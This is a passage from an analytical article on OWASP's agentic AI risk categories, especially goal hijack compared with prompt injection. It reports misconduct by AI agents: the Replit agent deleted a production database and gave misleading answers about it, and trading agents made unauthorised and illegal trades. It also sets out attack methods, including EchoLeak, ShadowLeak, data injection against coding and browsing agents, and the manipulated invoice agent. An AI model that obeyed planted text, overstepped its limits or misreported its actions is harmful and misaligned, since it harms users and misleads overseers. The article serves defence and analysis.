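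These rates could overstate or understate the real risk. The contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce, which a real attacker seldom would. But most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent also kept it out of its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met that condition. The 16% is the relevant figure for someone whose files the agent has deleted. The contest also counted every exploratory attempt, including clumsy ones by beginners, which lowered the rates.

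Skilled attacks succeeded far more often than average. When the researchers ran 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, against the other models, the attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. An attacker can therefore develop an attack once, against the most resistant model available, and reuse it against nearly any other. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out the same asymmetry, and notes that more capable models were not consistently more resistant.

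Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, used 1,130 attacks from the round held early that year, chosen because they transferred well between models. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. With 15 attempts, the chance was 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9% against the weakest version of GPT-5.6. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards, while the other firms' public services may have had some. That difference would, if anything, favour the competitors, but Anthropic still has a commercial interest in the comparison.

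Those attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic also reports tests with attackers that refine their methods against the test scenarios, and the results of these tests depend heavily on what the agent is doing. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding scenarios without safeguards, but in 29.7% of attempts when it operated a web browser. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.56% and 3.70%. The coding and browser tests used different attackers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar contrast. VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding setting, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when it worked through a graphical interface.

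How the injected text reaches the model also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when OpenAI attacked the model directly in chat, and higher rates when the attacks came through tools and outside content. A buyer who sees a single figure for a model's resistance to prompt injection should ask which kind of attack it measures.

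All of these tests used scenarios that the testers had built. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan has organised a three-week public contest against agents that companies have deployed. The contest's results should give a better idea of how far the laboratory figures apply to finished products.

### Why small chances add up

A low success rate protects an agent only if it meets few attacks. Suppose each hostile item that the agent reads succeeds with probability p. One item fails with probability 1 - p, and if the items are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

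1 - (1 - p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 50, the chance that at least one item succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If a better model reduced p to 0.2%, that chance would fall to about 10%. An attacker who could plant 500 items would raise it back to about 63%.

Here n counts only the hostile items, and for most agents nobody knows that number. If one item in a thousand were hostile, an agent would have to read 50,000 items to encounter 50 attacks. Dziemian and colleagues point out that agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. At 2,000 a day, reading that many would take 25 days.

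The formula assumes that p is the same for every item and that one attack's failure doesn't change the odds of the next succeeding. To check these assumptions, the table compares the formula's prediction with published test results. The results come from Anthropic (for Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol), The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and VentureBeat (for Opus 4.6). The models were tested without extra safeguards, except possibly GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.5, whose setup The Decoder doesn't specify.

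| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Testers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, fixed attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding, with reasoning | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
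| Opus 4.8, coding, with reasoning | 7.03% | 200 | over 99.9% | 58% (23 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success rate in every row, most of all where the attacker had many attempts. The most likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 is an extreme case. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was above 7%.

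Suppose half of all agents are immune to a certain attack and the other half are hijacked by it 4% of the time. The average is still 2%. After 50 hostile items, an agent from the weaker half has an 87% chance of having been hijacked, while an immune agent has none. The chance for an agent picked at random is therefore about 44%, instead of the 64% it would be if every agent were hijacked 2% of the time. But a company whose agent is in the weaker half still faces the 87% risk. A company has to test its own setup because the published average could be far too high or far too low for it.

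Attempts may also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Someone who sees which attempts fail can improve the next one, as the jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests shows. One planted text can also make another more convincing, as in the drift example, where the agent believed the page about the setup tool only because it had already decided to update the package. In such cases p rises from one item to the next, so a calculation based on the first attempt would understate the risk.

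### EchoLeak: a changed plan or one bad answer?

EchoLeak, the named case behind ASI01, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of the Aim Security team that found it.

The attacker sent an ordinary email to someone in the organisation. Its instructions were worded as though for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. The email covered many common office subjects to make Copilot more likely to retrieve it. When the employee later asked about one of those subjects, Copilot's search loaded the email into the model's context alongside internal material. The planted instructions then caused the model to write the most sensitive information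 in its context into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser sent the information out by loading the image, as in OWASP's web-page example.

Two further protections should have prevented this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed those written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside pages on request. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee never had to open the email or follow a link, although somebody had to ask Copilot a question that led it to the email.

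Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that the flaw was discovered in January 2025, fixed by Microsoft in May, and published on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Nobody has reported an actual theft by this method. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, considered it an extended variant of data-stealing attacks already seen in a dozen products.

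The attack manipulated a single response, according to its discoverers. Ravia describes Copilot as a chatbot that retrieves relevant material and then answers. The planted text arrived with the search results, so it could not have changed what Copilot searched for. The information at risk was whatever the context already held, such as retrieved files and earlier parts of the conversation. The attack could work within a single question and answer. It had several stages, but those after the model's answer happened in the browser and in Microsoft's Teams service, without further output from the model. Ravia's team classed it as indirect prompt injection under LLM01.

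Some later descriptions give Copilot a more active role. Reddy and Gujral write that the email could coerce Copilot into accessing internal files, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes the assistant retrieving data beyond the email. But in Reddy and Gujral's step-by-step account, the user asks for sensitive information and Copilot's answer leaks it, with no second search in between. They also say that Copilot could not send emails on its own. The variant in Sotiropoulos's slides, in which the agent emails the thread out, therefore describes a more capable system than the one Aim Security attacked.

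OWASP could still fit EchoLeak under its definition of ASI01, since the model took on the objective of finding secrets, which its user had not given it. However, EchoLeak belongs with LLM01 under OWASP's distinction between single responses and multi-step behaviour. It is strong evidence that attackers can steal data from a widely used product with a planted email, but it does little to show that planted text redirects an agent's plans.

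Other cases would have illustrated the entry better, such as an earlier flaw in the same Copilot product, found in February 2024. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a phishing email caused the assistant to call a tool, search the user's inbox for sensitive information and hide what it found in a link. The injected text added a search that the user never requested, but the attacker received nothing unless the user clicked the link.

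ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that carries out long searches, when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes how hidden instructions in an email led the agent to search the inbox for sensitive data and then visit an attacker's web address that included the data. The agent took both steps itself, using two different tools, during a task its user had set for another purpose. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, four months before OWASP published its list. No public evidence of victims has emerged. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the outgoing request might not have appeared in the user's browser or in an employer's monitoring of its own computers.

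## Where does goal hijack end and another agent risk begin?

In ShadowLeak, a planted email caused an agent to search its user's inbox and send what it found to an attacker. An analyst could record this as goal hijack (ASI01), since the agent took on a task its user never set, or as tool misuse (ASI02), since the harm came through tools the agent had permission to use. ASI01 overlaps with several other entries, and which one the analyst chooses affects what an organisation fixes and how it counts incidents.

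### Tool misuse (ASI02)

In his slides, Sotiropoulos describes tool misuse as an agent using valid tools for harmful ends, through sequences of actions that remain "in policy". Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* draws the boundary at permissions. The entry covers an agent that stays within its authorised privileges but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way, for example by deleting valuable data. The misuse can result from prompt injection, misalignment, unsafe delegation or an ambiguous instruction.

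ASI02 therefore depends on what the agent did with a tool, whatever the cause. ASI01 applies when an attacker changed the agent's objectives or decisions, regardless of what the agent did next. If an employee asks an agent to clear out old test files and it deletes a folder still in use, only ASI02 applies, because nobody attacked the agent. If an attacker plants a sentence that makes an agent's summary misleading, but the agent does no harm with its tools, only ASI01 applies.

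Many attacks meet both conditions, including Sotiropoulos's example for ASI02. An agent has a tool that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's input makes the agent treat current records as old, so it deletes them and then sends the summary and the affected data outside the organisation. The case also falls under ASI01's "decision pathways", because the attacker changed the agent's decision about which records to delete. The consequences don't distinguish the two entries either. Sotiropoulos's summary graphic lists stolen data, manipulated output and hijacked workflows under both, and adds only "unsafe operations" under ASI02.

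The threat document has the same overlap, as OWASP mentions NIST's "agent hijacking" under both tool misuse (T2) and T6. Three of the six scenarios for T2 have headings that begin "Tool Misuse or Agent Hijacking", which leaves it unclear whether these are two risks or two names for one. In the last of the three, an attacker uses prompt injection to manipulate the agent's goal, and the agent then runs a malicious command through a shell tool, which passes commands to the operating system. This scenario fits T6 because the goal is manipulated, and also T2 because the agent uses a tool to run the malicious command. NIST's term fits both threats because it covers the whole path from manipulated data to unintended action.

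Prompt injection is linked to even more threats. OWASP mentions it as a route to at least six of the seventeen: memory poisoning (T1), T2, T6, misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7), identity spoofing (T9) and human manipulation (T15). Knowing that an attack began with prompt injection is therefore not enough to classify it.

### Memory and context poisoning (ASI06)

ASI06 differs from ASI01 in how long the attacker's text lasts. Galileo paraphrases ASI06 as covering persistent corruption of stored context. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attack on Google's Gemini, in which an attacker delivers text written to make the assistant save it to long-term memory. The saved text alters facts and instructions that Gemini retrieves in later tasks, and it still gives wrong answers weeks afterwards.

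Persistence makes a practical difference because deleting the attacker's document doesn't delete the saved note. But Sotiropoulos's description of the entry also includes short-term context windows, and OWASP's definition of T1 covers short-term memory. Every indirect injection puts an attacker's text into the context, if only for one task. On that wider reading, the planted message in the email assistant's thread would count as context poisoning as soon as the search tool returned it, and ASI06 would cover nearly all of the indirect attacks that OWASP lists under ASI01. Only Galileo's narrower version gives an analyst a usable boundary.

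Even then, one attack can belong to both entries. Suppose an assistant reads a shared document and saves to memory a planted note that its user wants a copy of every summary sent to a certain address. The corruption persists, so ASI06 applies. ASI01 also applies to each later summary, because the assistant takes on a task the user never set, even though the documents it is summarizing contain nothing hostile.

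A false fact in memory can change what an agent does without changing its goal. In one of OWASP's scenarios for T1, an attacker repeatedly reinforces a false pricing rule until a travel agent's memory lists chartered flights as free, which allows bookings without payment. The agent's goal is still to book flights at the listed price, so ASI06 describes the attack better than ASI01, even though the false price has altered a decision pathway.

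### Insecure messages between agents (ASI07)

Sotiropoulos describes ASI07 as a fault in the channel between agents. The agents exchange plans and results without checking who sent a message or whether someone altered it on the way. In his example, an attacker registers a fake agent by copying a real one's descriptor, the record that tells other agents what it is. The other agents accept the fake and send it coordination messages, which lets the attacker intercept or modify privileged instructions.

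The two entries overlap in their wording. LatticeFlow, whose catalogue links the entries to controls and tests, lists "forged agent-to-agent messages" among the routes to ASI01. Sotiropoulos's graphic lists "goal manipulation" among the results of ASI07. If a travel agent books a different hotel because the fake agent told it to, the case fits both ASI07, which describes how the message got through, and ASI01, which describes its effect on the agent that received it.

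A genuine message can also contain an attacker's instruction. Suppose a research agent reads a planted web page and includes the page's instruction in a report to an email agent, which obeys it. A digital signature on the report would verify correctly, because the research agent did send it and nobody changed it on the way. Authentication, the main remedy for forged messages, would therefore not help. At first sight, this case belongs to ASI01. However, the ASI07 graphic also mentions a lack of "semantic validation", a check on whether a message's content makes sense. On that wording, the report falls under ASI07 too.

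The distinction between forged and contaminated messages is still useful, because signatures help only with forged ones. The list blurs this distinction by including both under one entry.

Sotiropoulos's slides contain one more overlap, probably a drafting error. In a cascading failure (ASI08), one corrupted output causes harm across several agents, but the slides' explanation of this risk repeats the explanation of ASI06 almost word for word. It describes how attackers put misleading content into context and memory, but does not cover how a failure spreads.

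### Rogue agents (ASI10)

Vendors who paraphrase OWASP disagree about where ASI10 begins. According to Galileo, it covers drift that no attacker is driving. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* instead applies the entry to the loss of "behavioral integrity" once an agent has begun to diverge, even if the original cause was goal hijack, prompt injection or supply chain tampering. Sotiropoulos's slides support this reading, since they list "repeated injections" among the causes and describe a rogue agent as "misaligned or compromised".

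Aikido's example of an agent that keeps sending data out after a single injection tests both versions. The first transmission is a goal hijack. If the agent is still sending files a week later, it is a rogue agent under PointGuard AI's version, because it now behaves badly without further intervention. Under Galileo's version, the answer depends on whether an attacker who acted once, a week ago, is still "driving" it. If the agent saved the instruction in its memory, the attacker's text is present on every run, and ASI06 explains the behaviour better than calling the agent rogue does.

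An analyst can't distinguish goal hijack from a rogue agent by looking at the agent's actions. Snyk's *Rogue agents* points out that each action of a rogue agent may look reasonable by itself, and the harm is visible only in the pattern. The same is true of gradual plan injection, in which an attacker supplies sub-goals one by one.

OWASP's threat document contains the same disagreement in its two accounts of T7, misaligned and deceptive behaviours. In the summary table, these behaviours arise when agents develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input". In the longer description, they occur when "attackers exploit prompt injection vulnerabilities" or when an agent tends to bypass constraints to reach its goal. A company that followed the table would exclude every case with an attacker from T7, but under the longer description it would include many cases that also match T6.

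The table is the better guide, because none of the five scenarios under T7 mentions an attacker. In one, a trading agent prioritises its profit targets and makes unauthorised trades. In another, an agent learns sensitive information about a planned merger and trades on it illegally. Both agents still pursue the operator's goal of making money, but they break the limits on how to pursue it. A hijacked agent may respect every limit on its tools while pursuing someone else's goal.

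### One attack, several entries

Suppose a company's accounts agent reads statements from suppliers, keeps notes in long-term memory and prepares payments. An attacker sends a statement that appears to come from a regular supplier. In hidden text, the attacker claims that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number and asks the reader to save it for future invoices. The agent summarises the statement, as its user asked, but also saves the number.

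Three weeks later, an employee tells the agent to pay the month's outstanding invoices. The agent recalls the note and enters the attacker's account number as that supplier's. A clerk has to approve large transfers, so the agent adds that the payment details match its records, which is true. The clerk approves the transfer, and the agent repeats the process the following month.

| Stage | What happened | Matching entry |
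|---|---|---|
| Reading | Hidden text added an action to the agent's task | ASI01, goal hijack |
| Saving | A false account number entered long-term memory | ASI06, memory and context poisoning |
| Paying | The agent used its payment tool within its permissions, with a harmful result | ASI02, tool misuse |
| Approving | The clerk relied on the agent's assurance | ASI09, exploitation of human trust |
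| Repeating | The agent continued without further action by the attacker | ASI10, rogue agents, on PointGuard AI's reading |

The attack matches three entries by the time the money is sent, four if a person approves the payment, and five if the agent continues. If one agent had read the statement and another had made the payment, the attack could also have matched a sixth entry, ASI07, because of its reference to "semantic validation".

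OWASP's own examples combine entries similarly. In Sotiropoulos's example of ASI09, a poisoned memory entry influences an assistant's checks, so it declares a supplier payment safe, and a finance operator then approves the fraudulent payment. In another version, from OWASP's threat document, an attacker uses indirect prompt injection to replace a supplier's bank details with their own, and the user trusts the assistant and makes the transfer. OWASP places this under human manipulation (T15), though the attack would also fit T6 if the altered details count as a manipulated decision.

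Goal hijack is the least certain match in the table. On the day of payment, the agent's goal was to pay the supplier, as the employee had asked, but it had the wrong account number. The only added task was to save a note, which many agents do routinely without being asked. If the hidden text had only stated the new number and the agent had saved it as part of that routine, an analyst could find no added task at any stage. ASI01 would then apply only because its definition also covers decision pathways.

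### When the attacker falsifies the facts

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, study attacks of this kind systematically. They distinguish two kinds of data in an agent's context. The application or a tool generates some of it, such as an email's sender address or the record of which tools have already run, and outsiders write the rest, such as the email's body. In agent data injection, the attacker makes outside text look like the application's own records, and the model mistakes it for them.

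Their notation shows how this differs from a planted instruction. Let M be the model, I its instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text. The attacker can only add A to U. When an ordinary instruction injection succeeds, the model responds almost as if A had been part of its instructions:

M(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ M(I + A, (T, U))

When data injection succeeds, the model responds almost as if A had been part of the trusted data:

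M(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ M(I, (T + A, U))

The input on the left is the same in both cases. In the second, I also stays the same, and the agent continues the user's task using facts the attacker supplied. When an email contains an ordinary lie, such as a claim that a firm has closed, the agent can at least consider who wrote it, but data injection can falsify the authorship as well.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on products in use. In one case, a user asks a browsing agent to summarise the reviews of a product, and a planted review leads the agent to press what appears to be a "read more" button but is actually the purchase button. This worked against Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed against OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which labels the parts of a page with random codes that an attacker can't easily predict.

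The other two demonstrations used the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In the first, a developer tells the agent to apply a fix only if one of the project's maintainers recommended it. A stranger posts a comment that looks to the model as if it contains a maintainer's recommendation, and the agent runs the stranger's command. In the second, a developer asks the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it is safe. The person who submitted the change also supplies a false record of the review, so the agent approves harmless code it never fetched and merges the harmful code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the researchers' reports.

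The researchers also measured how often models mistake an outsider's text for part of the data's structure. Across six models, the attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts with data in JSON, a common format for structured records, and in 33.3% to 100% with data from web pages. They then added data injection to AgentDojo, the testing framework that CAISI had used, and ran it against agents with leading defences. Planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while data injection succeeded in up to 50%, the worst result among the defences tested. This shows that an agent can resist planted instructions very well and still be vulnerable to planted facts.

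Whether this is goal hijack depends on which part of OWASP's text you use. It doesn't fit Sotiropoulos's short description, an agent "steered toward someone else's objectives", because the browsing agent was still trying to summarise reviews. It does fit the definition, because the attacker altered the agent's decision pathway through external data. The purchase also counts as tool misuse, since the agent pressed a button it had access to and produced a result its user didn't want. ASI06 fits too if false data in a context window is enough, since Sotiropoulos's graphic for that entry refers to planting "false knowledge".

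Choi and colleagues draw the contrast with instruction injection a little too sharply. They write that an agent under instruction injection performs the attacker's task instead of the user's. In the email attack, the assistant performs both, so the user can't tell from the summary which kind of attack has taken place. The two kinds differ in whether the agent acted on an order from the attacker or on a false fact.

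That difference affects the defence. Some products use a second model to check whether an agent's planned action matches the user's request. Choi and colleagues point out that data injection leaves the task consistent with that request, so the check won't detect it. If a company takes ASI01's name literally and builds a control that looks only for goals the user didn't set, the control will let the agent merge a code change falsely marked as reviewed.

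### When there is no attacker

The Replit incident is a boundary case because it looked like goal hijack from the outside, although no outsider had planted anything. In Sotiropoulos's account, an autonomous coding agent invented a maintenance task that neither its user nor its operator had set, and ran a command that deleted a production database. It then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion.

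ASI01 requires an attacker, so it doesn't apply to this incident. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the incident under ASI10, but OWASP's threat document presents it as a supply chain attack and gives a different account. In that account, the agent imagined a false database, deleted the real one and produced false test results. OWASP blames weak separation between test and production systems, tools without a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) and unvalidated prompts. A supply chain attack normally means that someone tampered with a component on its way to the user, and nobody did that here.

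OWASP also classifies the Amazon Q incident in two ways. An attacker added a prompt to the code repository of Amazon's coding assistant that told the assistant to "wipe the system to a near-factory state", and Amazon unknowingly published it in an update that reached thousands of developers. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the incident as their example of tool misuse, while the threat document lists it under supply chain. Supply chain is the better fit because, by OWASP's own account, the prompt failed to run as intended, so no tool misuse took place. Goal hijack would also be defensible, since the attacker had changed what the assistant was supposed to do.

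If OWASP's authors could place the same two incidents under different headings in documents released together, a company's own analysts will do so too.

Investigators would also find it hard to establish that no attacker was involved. They would have to examine everything the agent read before it changed course, including recalled memory and the results of every tool call. If the logs omit any of this, investigators can't tell whether the agent invented the task or somebody planted it, and they should record the cause as unknown. Filing such a case under ASI10 by default would end the search for an attacker too early.

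### Which distinctions help an analyst

Speakeasy's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10, explained* defends the division between goal hijack, tool misuse, unexpected code execution (ASI05) and rogue agents by saying that "each has a different enforcement answer". This is a good argument for separate controls. In the accounts agent's case, a rule allowing payments only to account numbers a person has confirmed would have stopped the theft at the payment stage, whether the false number came from a hidden instruction, a forged record or a mistake. The different enforcement answers are a weaker argument for assigning each incident to one entry, since the theft called for changes at several stages.

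Some of the distinctions change what an investigator does next. If an attacker's text caused the behaviour, the investigator has to find where it came from and which other agents read it. If not, they examine the model, its instructions and its permissions. If the text reached long-term memory, someone has to remove it and check every task that used it. If a message between agents was forged, the company needs to authenticate senders, but authentication won't help if the message was genuine but contaminated. The top ten has no entry for the distinction between following an order and acting on false information, but an investigator should also ask which the agent did, because a control that detects foreign goals may miss false information.

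The boundary between ASI01 and ASI02 depends instead on whether the analyst looks at the point where the agent's decision changed or at the action that did the damage. Most serious attacks include both. PointGuard AI's boundary between ASI01 and ASI10 likewise depends on whether the analyst looks at the first bad action or the later ones.

The distinction matters most when people count incidents. If two security teams see identical attacks, the one that files each case by its earliest cause will report many goal hijacks, while the one that files by the final action will report mostly tool misuse. Either rule works if the team keeps to it and also records the other stages. Otherwise, a change in the ranking from one year to the next could come from a change in filing.

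## What does goal hijack add to the LLM01 entry?

OWASP's entries on prompt injection (LLM01:2025) and goal hijack (ASI01) differ most in the target of the attack. LLM01:2025 covers attacks on a model's behaviour or output, while ASI01 covers attacks on an agent's goals and how it makes decisions. The table compares the entries on this and four other points.

| Point | LLM01:2025 | ASI01 |
|---|---|---|
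| Object attacked | The model's behaviour or output | The agent's objectives, task selection or decision pathways |
| Entry routes | A user's prompt, or outside content such as websites, files and images | Prompts, tool outputs, doctored files, messages between agents, external data |
| Time span | No stated limit | Several steps of a task |
| Harm | Leaked data, manipulated content, unauthorised use of functions, commands in connected systems, manipulated decisions | Leaked data, manipulated output, hijacked workflows |
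| Controls | Filtering, marking untrusted content, a fixed role, least access, human approval, output checks, adversarial testing | The LLM01:2025 safeguards, plus checks of planned actions against the authorised task and monitoring of goals and tool use |

ASI01 lists more attack routes than LLM01:2025, but the longer list adds little. Tool outputs and messages from other agents are both outside text that the model reads, so attacks through them were already prompt injection under LLM01:2025. The longer list is still a better checklist, because a developer told to think about "websites and files" could easily forget that agents also read each other's messages.

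The harms overlap as well. SecureFlag's *Agent Goal Hijack Vulnerability in LLM* describes the effects of ASI01 as problems of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the categories security specialists use for almost any attack. For controls, OWASP advises developers to treat all natural-language input as untrusted and to pass it through the safeguards in the older entry, LLM01:2025, before it can influence an agent's goals, plans or tool calls. ASI01 therefore adds most on what the attack targets, how long it lasts and how to monitor the agent's actions.

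### Does LLM01 stop at a single response?

OWASP justifies the new entry by distinguishing an attack on a single model response from one that redirects behaviour over many steps, a contrast Brownpipe summarises. Speakeasy likewise writes that the LLM list describes risks "at the model-call boundary" and wasn't designed for systems that cross it repeatedly.

An attacker can cause two of the more serious harms in LLM01:2025, arbitrary commands in connected systems and the manipulation of critical decisions, by altering a single response. In one response, a model can request the deletion of a database table or recommend refusing a loan, even though the resulting damage happens outside the model.

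The direct injection example in OWASP's LLM01 entry, a support chatbot told to query private data and send emails, is better evidence that the entry covers multi-step behaviour. If the emails are to contain what the query found, the model has to request the query, read the result and then write the emails. That takes at least two calls to the model, and the later call depends on the result of the earlier one.

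OWASP could reply that it has only the typical case in mind. That would be fair, since its example of a web page with hidden instructions ends with one answer, and LLM01:2025 doesn't explain how one altered response affects the next. LLM01:2025 therefore includes multi-step attacks but doesn't describe them. On this reading, ASI01 describes more fully some of the attacks that LLM01:2025 already covers, so the two entries overlap.

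Others distinguish goal hijack from prompt injection more sharply than OWASP's texts justify. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* states that goal hijacking has "no single-turn equivalent", but Perez and Ribeiro used the term "goal hijacking" in 2022 for an attack on a model that answers once. A table by Adversa AI, a security vendor, describes prompt injection as transient, whereas goal hijack persists across execution cycles, turns every available tool into a weapon and achieves "complete behavioral subversion". Few real attacks would fit that description; in Sotiropoulos's email example, the agent misuses its access to one mailbox during one task.

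Adversa AI's version is more useful: "Prompt injection is a technique; goal hijack is an outcome." An analyst could use LLM01 to record how the attacker got in and ASI01 to record what the attacker achieved. Some incidents would need only one label, such as an injection that fails to redirect the agent. A hijack could also happen without injection. Adversa AI lists tampering with an agent's configuration as one route, and an attacker who does that doesn't need to trick the model. OWASP doesn't apply the distinction consistently, because LLM01:2025 also lists outcomes, but the distinction still gives analysts a reason to keep both labels.

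### The case for judging whole tasks

The best argument for ASI01 is that it makes the task the unit of analysis. A tester working from LLM01:2025 would naturally give the model a hostile input and check whether the response changed, while one using ASI01 would give the agent a job and check whether everything it did was part of that job.

An agent's failure rate can differ considerably depending on whether it is counted by response or by task. Suppose an agent carries out 100 tasks, with 20 model responses in each, and planted text causes one harmful tool call in each of 10 tasks. The failure rate is 0.5% by response (10 in 2,000) and 10% by task (10 in 100). The rate by task is more relevant to a company deciding whether to use the agent, because one harmful call can steal a file even if the other 19 responses in that task are harmless.

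Counting by response can also miss the later effects of an attack. SecureFlag points out that an attacker who has influenced the goal can affect every following step. If planted text adds a false step to the agent's plan, a tester who judged each later response against its context would find nothing wrong, because each one follows the plan.

Speakeasy makes the related point that agents fail by "behaving correctly according to their instruction" in situations their developers didn't foresee. This applies particularly to drift. Under LLM01:2025, an analyst has to identify the behaviour or output that the attacker altered, but with drift each output may look unaltered on its own.

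ASI01 also changes what OWASP tells defenders to watch. The seven measures in LLM01:2025 cover the model's input and output, its access, human approval and testing. None involves recording the agent's plan or comparing it with the task. A company could therefore follow all seven and still have no log showing when its agent departed from the task.

This last argument supports the advice more than it supports a separate entry. OWASP could have added monitoring to LLM01 as an eighth measure. But a simple chatbot has no plan that could be monitored, so the advice makes sense in a list for people who build agents.

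### Excessive Agency and the case against

One argument against making ASI01 a separate entry is that it has the same cause as ordinary prompt injection (LLM01). According to SecureFlag, agents confuse instructions with other content. If researchers found a way to make models separate the two reliably, it would remove most of what OWASP describes under either entry.

OWASP also had an entry, LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency, for damaging actions that an application takes in response to unexpected or manipulated model output, whatever caused that output. OWASP traces the problem to applications that give the model more functions or wider permissions than it needs, or too much freedom to act without approval.

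One of its examples is an assistant that should only summarise a user's incoming mail, but whose mail extension can also send messages. A malicious email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Sotiropoulos later used nearly the same email attack to explain goal hijack. OWASP's remedies are to use an extension that can only read mail, to restrict the assistant's permissions to reading, or to have the user press "send".

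OWASP writes in its threat document that LLM applications can show agentic behaviour "as part of the Excessive Agency" entry, and that tool misuse relates to the same entry but brings new complexities. It describes agentic threats in general as "either new or agentic variations of existing threats", so T6 could be a variation of an existing threat.

In the same document, OWASP says that agent frameworks make supply chain risks worse, but that it added no new threat for them because the LLM list already covers the supply chain. It similarly treats poisoned document collections as a basic problem of language models and refers readers to the LLM list. If OWASP had applied this rule to prompt injection, which agents also make worse, it would have had little reason to create T6.

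OWASP did not follow the rule. Its agentic top ten has an entry on the supply chain (ASI04), so OWASP evidently decided that a known risk could have its own entry when agents change how it works. This is a reasonable way to edit a list, but it is a lower standard than showing that a threat is new.

For some attacks, ASI01 adds nothing to what LLM01 and Excessive Agency already cover together. OWASP's threat document describes a "confused deputy", a program with higher privileges than its user, who tricks it into misusing them. In its example, an attacker gets an agent to run high-privilege database queries that the attacker could not run directly. LLM01 covers the trick, and Excessive Agency covers the surplus privileges. The attack fails if the developer removes those privileges.

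An agent that pays suppliers is a harder case because it needs the ability to pay, and a careful operator may already have limited it to paying approved suppliers and nothing else. An attacker can still plant text that gets it to pay one approved supplier for work another did. The operator can't fix this by removing excess agency, because the agent has none. LLM01:2025 covers the attack as a manipulated decision, but apart from human approval, its measures mostly concern the text and the agent's access. The operator would gain more from checking each payment against the purchase order, which means comparing the action with the task.

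LLM01 and Excessive Agency can therefore classify nearly every case. ASI01 adds advice for agents whose ordinary work requires dangerous powers, since cutting their permissions helps only up to a point.

### The invoice agent

In *Agentic Threats*, Howe demonstrated an insecure invoice agent in 2025, which shows how these categories apply to a particular attack. Howe runs the company Growth Cyber and leads developer engagement for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. The agent was inspired by FinBot, OWASP's practice target for people who build or defend agents. OWASP (2026) describes FinBot as a simulated financial services application with several agents and real tool access, and calls it the "Juice Shop for the Agentic AI", after its deliberately insecure web shop.

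The agent had a $20,000 limit on invoices and an instruction to process them quickly. Howe first submitted an invoice $1,000 over the limit, and the agent refused it, then refused again when she argued. She then tried to find out what was in its system prompt by asking questions such as how it decided whether to approve an invoice. Once she knew it was meant to work quickly, she stressed that the invoice was urgent, and the agent approved it.

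Howe listed three categories that could explain the result: LLM01, which she called a "bit of a stretch"; system prompt leakage, then seventh on the LLM list; and T6, the threat document's entry on goal manipulation. The agentic top ten did not yet exist, so T6 was the closest thing to ASI01.

Howe's prompts fit the wording of OWASP's definition of LLM01 because they altered the model's behaviour in an unintended way. Approving an invoice is also the kind of decision OWASP means when it lists manipulated decisions among the harms.

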